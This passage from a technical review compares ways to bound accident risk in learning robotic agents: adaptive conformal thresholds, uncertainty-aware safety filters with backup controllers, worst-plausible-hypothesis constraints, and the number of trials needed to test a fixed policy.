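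$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even if the agent keeps changing its policy. But it limits only the long-run frequency of misses, not the chance of a miss at any given moment.

With a target of 0.1%, the rule offers little protection against a single fatal error. Suppose $\lambda = 0.05$, the value Huriot and colleagues used in one of their experiments. A miss pushes $\alpha_t$ below zero, which makes the interval infinitely wide. Each success then raises $\alpha_t$ by only 0.00005, so the interval stays infinite for roughly the next thousand steps. The average is about one miss per thousand steps because the agent stops relying on its predictions after each miss, which is too late if the miss is an irreversible accident.

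Huriot and colleagues used the rule to set the threshold of a learned safety filter that works from camera images. When the filter overestimates an action's safety, the rule raises the threshold, so the filter hands control to its backup policy sooner. They tested it on CarGoal, a simulated task in which a car drives to a series of goals among obstacles. Each row of the table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

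| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under backup policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha$ = 50% | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha$ = 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, $\alpha$ = 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive filter reduced unsafe steps by 61% to 86% compared with the fixed threshold, while using the backup policy about as much, so its interventions were better timed. However, every filtered car reached far fewer goals than the unfiltered one.

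But a step counts as unsafe here if the learned value function assigns it a value below zero, regardless of whether the car hits anything. Huriot and colleagues report neither collisions nor the measured miss rate. The update has the same limitation, because it checks each prediction largely against the value function's own estimate one step later. If the value function does not recognise a kind of obstacle, both estimates can be high, and the filter then detects no error.

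The miss rate also differs from the rate of unsafe steps. In a simpler driving task with $\alpha = 20\%$, the value function was below the safety threshold on at most 0.4% of the adaptive filter's steps.

### Uncertainty thresholds with a backup controller

An agent can also hand over control when its uncertainty is high. Shithil and Liu's filter did this, and UPSi's certain set applies a similar threshold to plans. Such a threshold only requires the uncertainty to rank situations correctly.

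Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a safety filter for robots that learn from images. An ensemble predicts the next state in a world model's compressed representation. If the members disagree by more than a set threshold, the filter counts the predicted step as a failure, just like a collision. The filter learns a value function and a backup policy for avoiding both kinds of failure, so the robot can turn back before it reaches an unfamiliar state, where the backup policy might not work.

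The filter has to measure disagreement about the step, not just check whether the predicted state looks familiar. Seo and colleagues show why with a simulated car that never entered a certain region in its model's training data. For a drive into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place outside it. The predicted state looked familiar, although the prediction was absurd. Vakalis observed a similar drift towards the training data in other world models.

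To set the threshold, Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction on held-out trajectories from the same source as the training data. For each trajectory, they find the uncertainty level that all but a small share of its steps stay below. They then choose a threshold above this level for most of the trajectories. This guarantees that few new trajectories of the same kind will exceed the threshold on more than the permitted share of their steps. The guarantee limits false alarms, but because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar situations, it does not limit how often the filter misses a danger.

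The choice of threshold made a large difference in a simulated driving task with a known answer. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states recognised to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states recognised to 85%.

Seo and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions:

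| What the filter avoids | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and high epistemic uncertainty | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and high total uncertainty | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

Adding epistemic uncertainty cut failures by a third and raised the success rate. A threshold on total uncertainty, which includes noise, led to slightly fewer failures, but the arm often did not finish. The epistemic filter still failed in a fifth of the trials, and Seo and colleagues do not claim a bound on the whole system's failure rate. They note that the model can be wrong about familiar steps, and that the ensemble may not reflect the world model's uncertainty because the two are separate.

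The backup controller matters as much as the detector. Suppose a robot gets into danger in 5% of episodes, the detector recognises 90% of these, and the backup rescues the robot in 80% of the recognised cases. The remaining accident risk is 1.4% per episode, and even a perfect detector would reduce it only to 1%. False alarms can add risk too. If the detector also triggers the backup in 10% of the safe episodes, and the backup causes an accident in 2% of those, the risk rises by about 0.2 percentage points. False alarms alone would then exceed a risk limit of 0.1%. Filter 2 on the highway may have had this problem.

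Where no reliable backup exists, a designer can apply the threshold before deployment. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, train a policy and an ensemble of critics in simulation, then measure how much the critics disagree on a small dataset from the real environment. If the disagreement is above a threshold, they make the simulations more varied, retrain and check again, without the robot ever having to try an untested policy in the real environment.

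The check averages disagreement over the dataset, so it can miss a few dangerous states. The loop also stops the first time the disagreement is low enough, which selects for underestimates just as a search over policies does. Once the policy is in use, the check does nothing if the robot meets a situation that was not in the dataset.

### Constraining the worst plausible model

A designer who distrusts averages over the posterior can instead limit the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis that remains plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from most to least probable after data $D$, and keep hypothesis $i$ if

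$$P(i \mid D) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{j \,\le\, i} P(j \mid D),$$

where the sum covers $i$ and all the hypotheses ranked above it. The agent rejects an action if any of the hypotheses it kept predicts a risk above the limit.

In the doorway example, the hypothesis that the door locks has a probability of 5%, so the robot keeps it if $\alpha$ is 0.05 or less. Under that hypothesis, the robot has a 100% chance of being trapped, so it stays out. With the average constraint, it would have gone in at δ = 0.9.

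The guarantee relies on a property of exact posteriors. If the true hypothesis $i^*$ has prior probability $P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its posterior never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, however much data the agent collects. (This δ is an allowed chance of error, not the safety level of the return guarantee.) If the designer sets $\alpha$ below $\delta P(i^*)$, the true hypothesis stays in the set with the same probability, and the highest predicted risk is then at least the true risk. The bound applies to every action at every step, so searching through many actions doesn't make it more likely to fail.

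The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious. In the experiment with ten unknown bits, each hypothesis had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, so 95% confidence required $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The agent rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, but rejected few and often died when it was close to 1. At values in between, it performed much like an agent that used the average over the posterior.

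Bengio and colleagues also found a case where good average results were misleading. With a large $\alpha$, the constraint overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm.

Unusually, the exact weights in an approximate posterior matter little for this constraint. If the approximation gives the true hypothesis a tenth of its correct probability, the designer can compensate by making $\alpha$ ten times smaller. But if the approximation omits a hypothesis, as a variational posterior or a small ensemble can do with the locked door, no positive $\alpha$ can restore it. For this constraint, an approximation that covers many hypotheses with poor weights would be better than one that describes a few hypotheses accurately.

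The idea is also hard to apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes a countable list of hypotheses, but a network's weights vary continuously and any single setting has a posterior probability of zero, so the designer would have to group the settings somehow. Bengio and colleagues also expect that finding the plausible set will be much harder than approximating the posterior, and they leave the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

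### Testing one fixed policy

Direct testing doesn't depend on the posterior. If a policy fails with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-r)^N$. For $r = 0.1\%$, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 trials, so a designer who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1% needs that many trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the total rises to about 4,740. At ten minutes per trial, 2,995 trials would take about three weeks of continuous testing.

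Tabbara and colleagues add a test of this kind to their method, because the intervals behind the filter may not hold once the filter changes the car's behaviour. They hold the finished filter fixed, run it from new random starting states and count the trajectories that fail. This count includes failures from every source of error, whether the value function, the backup policy or the switching between them.

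The trials must be independent draws from the conditions of use. Sending a robot through the same door 2,995 times shows only that this door reopens, and the next building may have a door that locks. Trials in a simulator measure the risk in the simulator, and trials on real hardware are possible only if someone can intervene in time or the robot's failures are tolerable.

The result also applies only to a fixed policy, so it no longer holds once a learning agent updates. Testing several policies and keeping one that passes requires more trials. If 100 policies each had a true risk of 0.1%, at least one would almost certainly complete 2,995 trials without a failure by luck. To keep the chance of this at 5%, each policy would need about 7,600 such trials.
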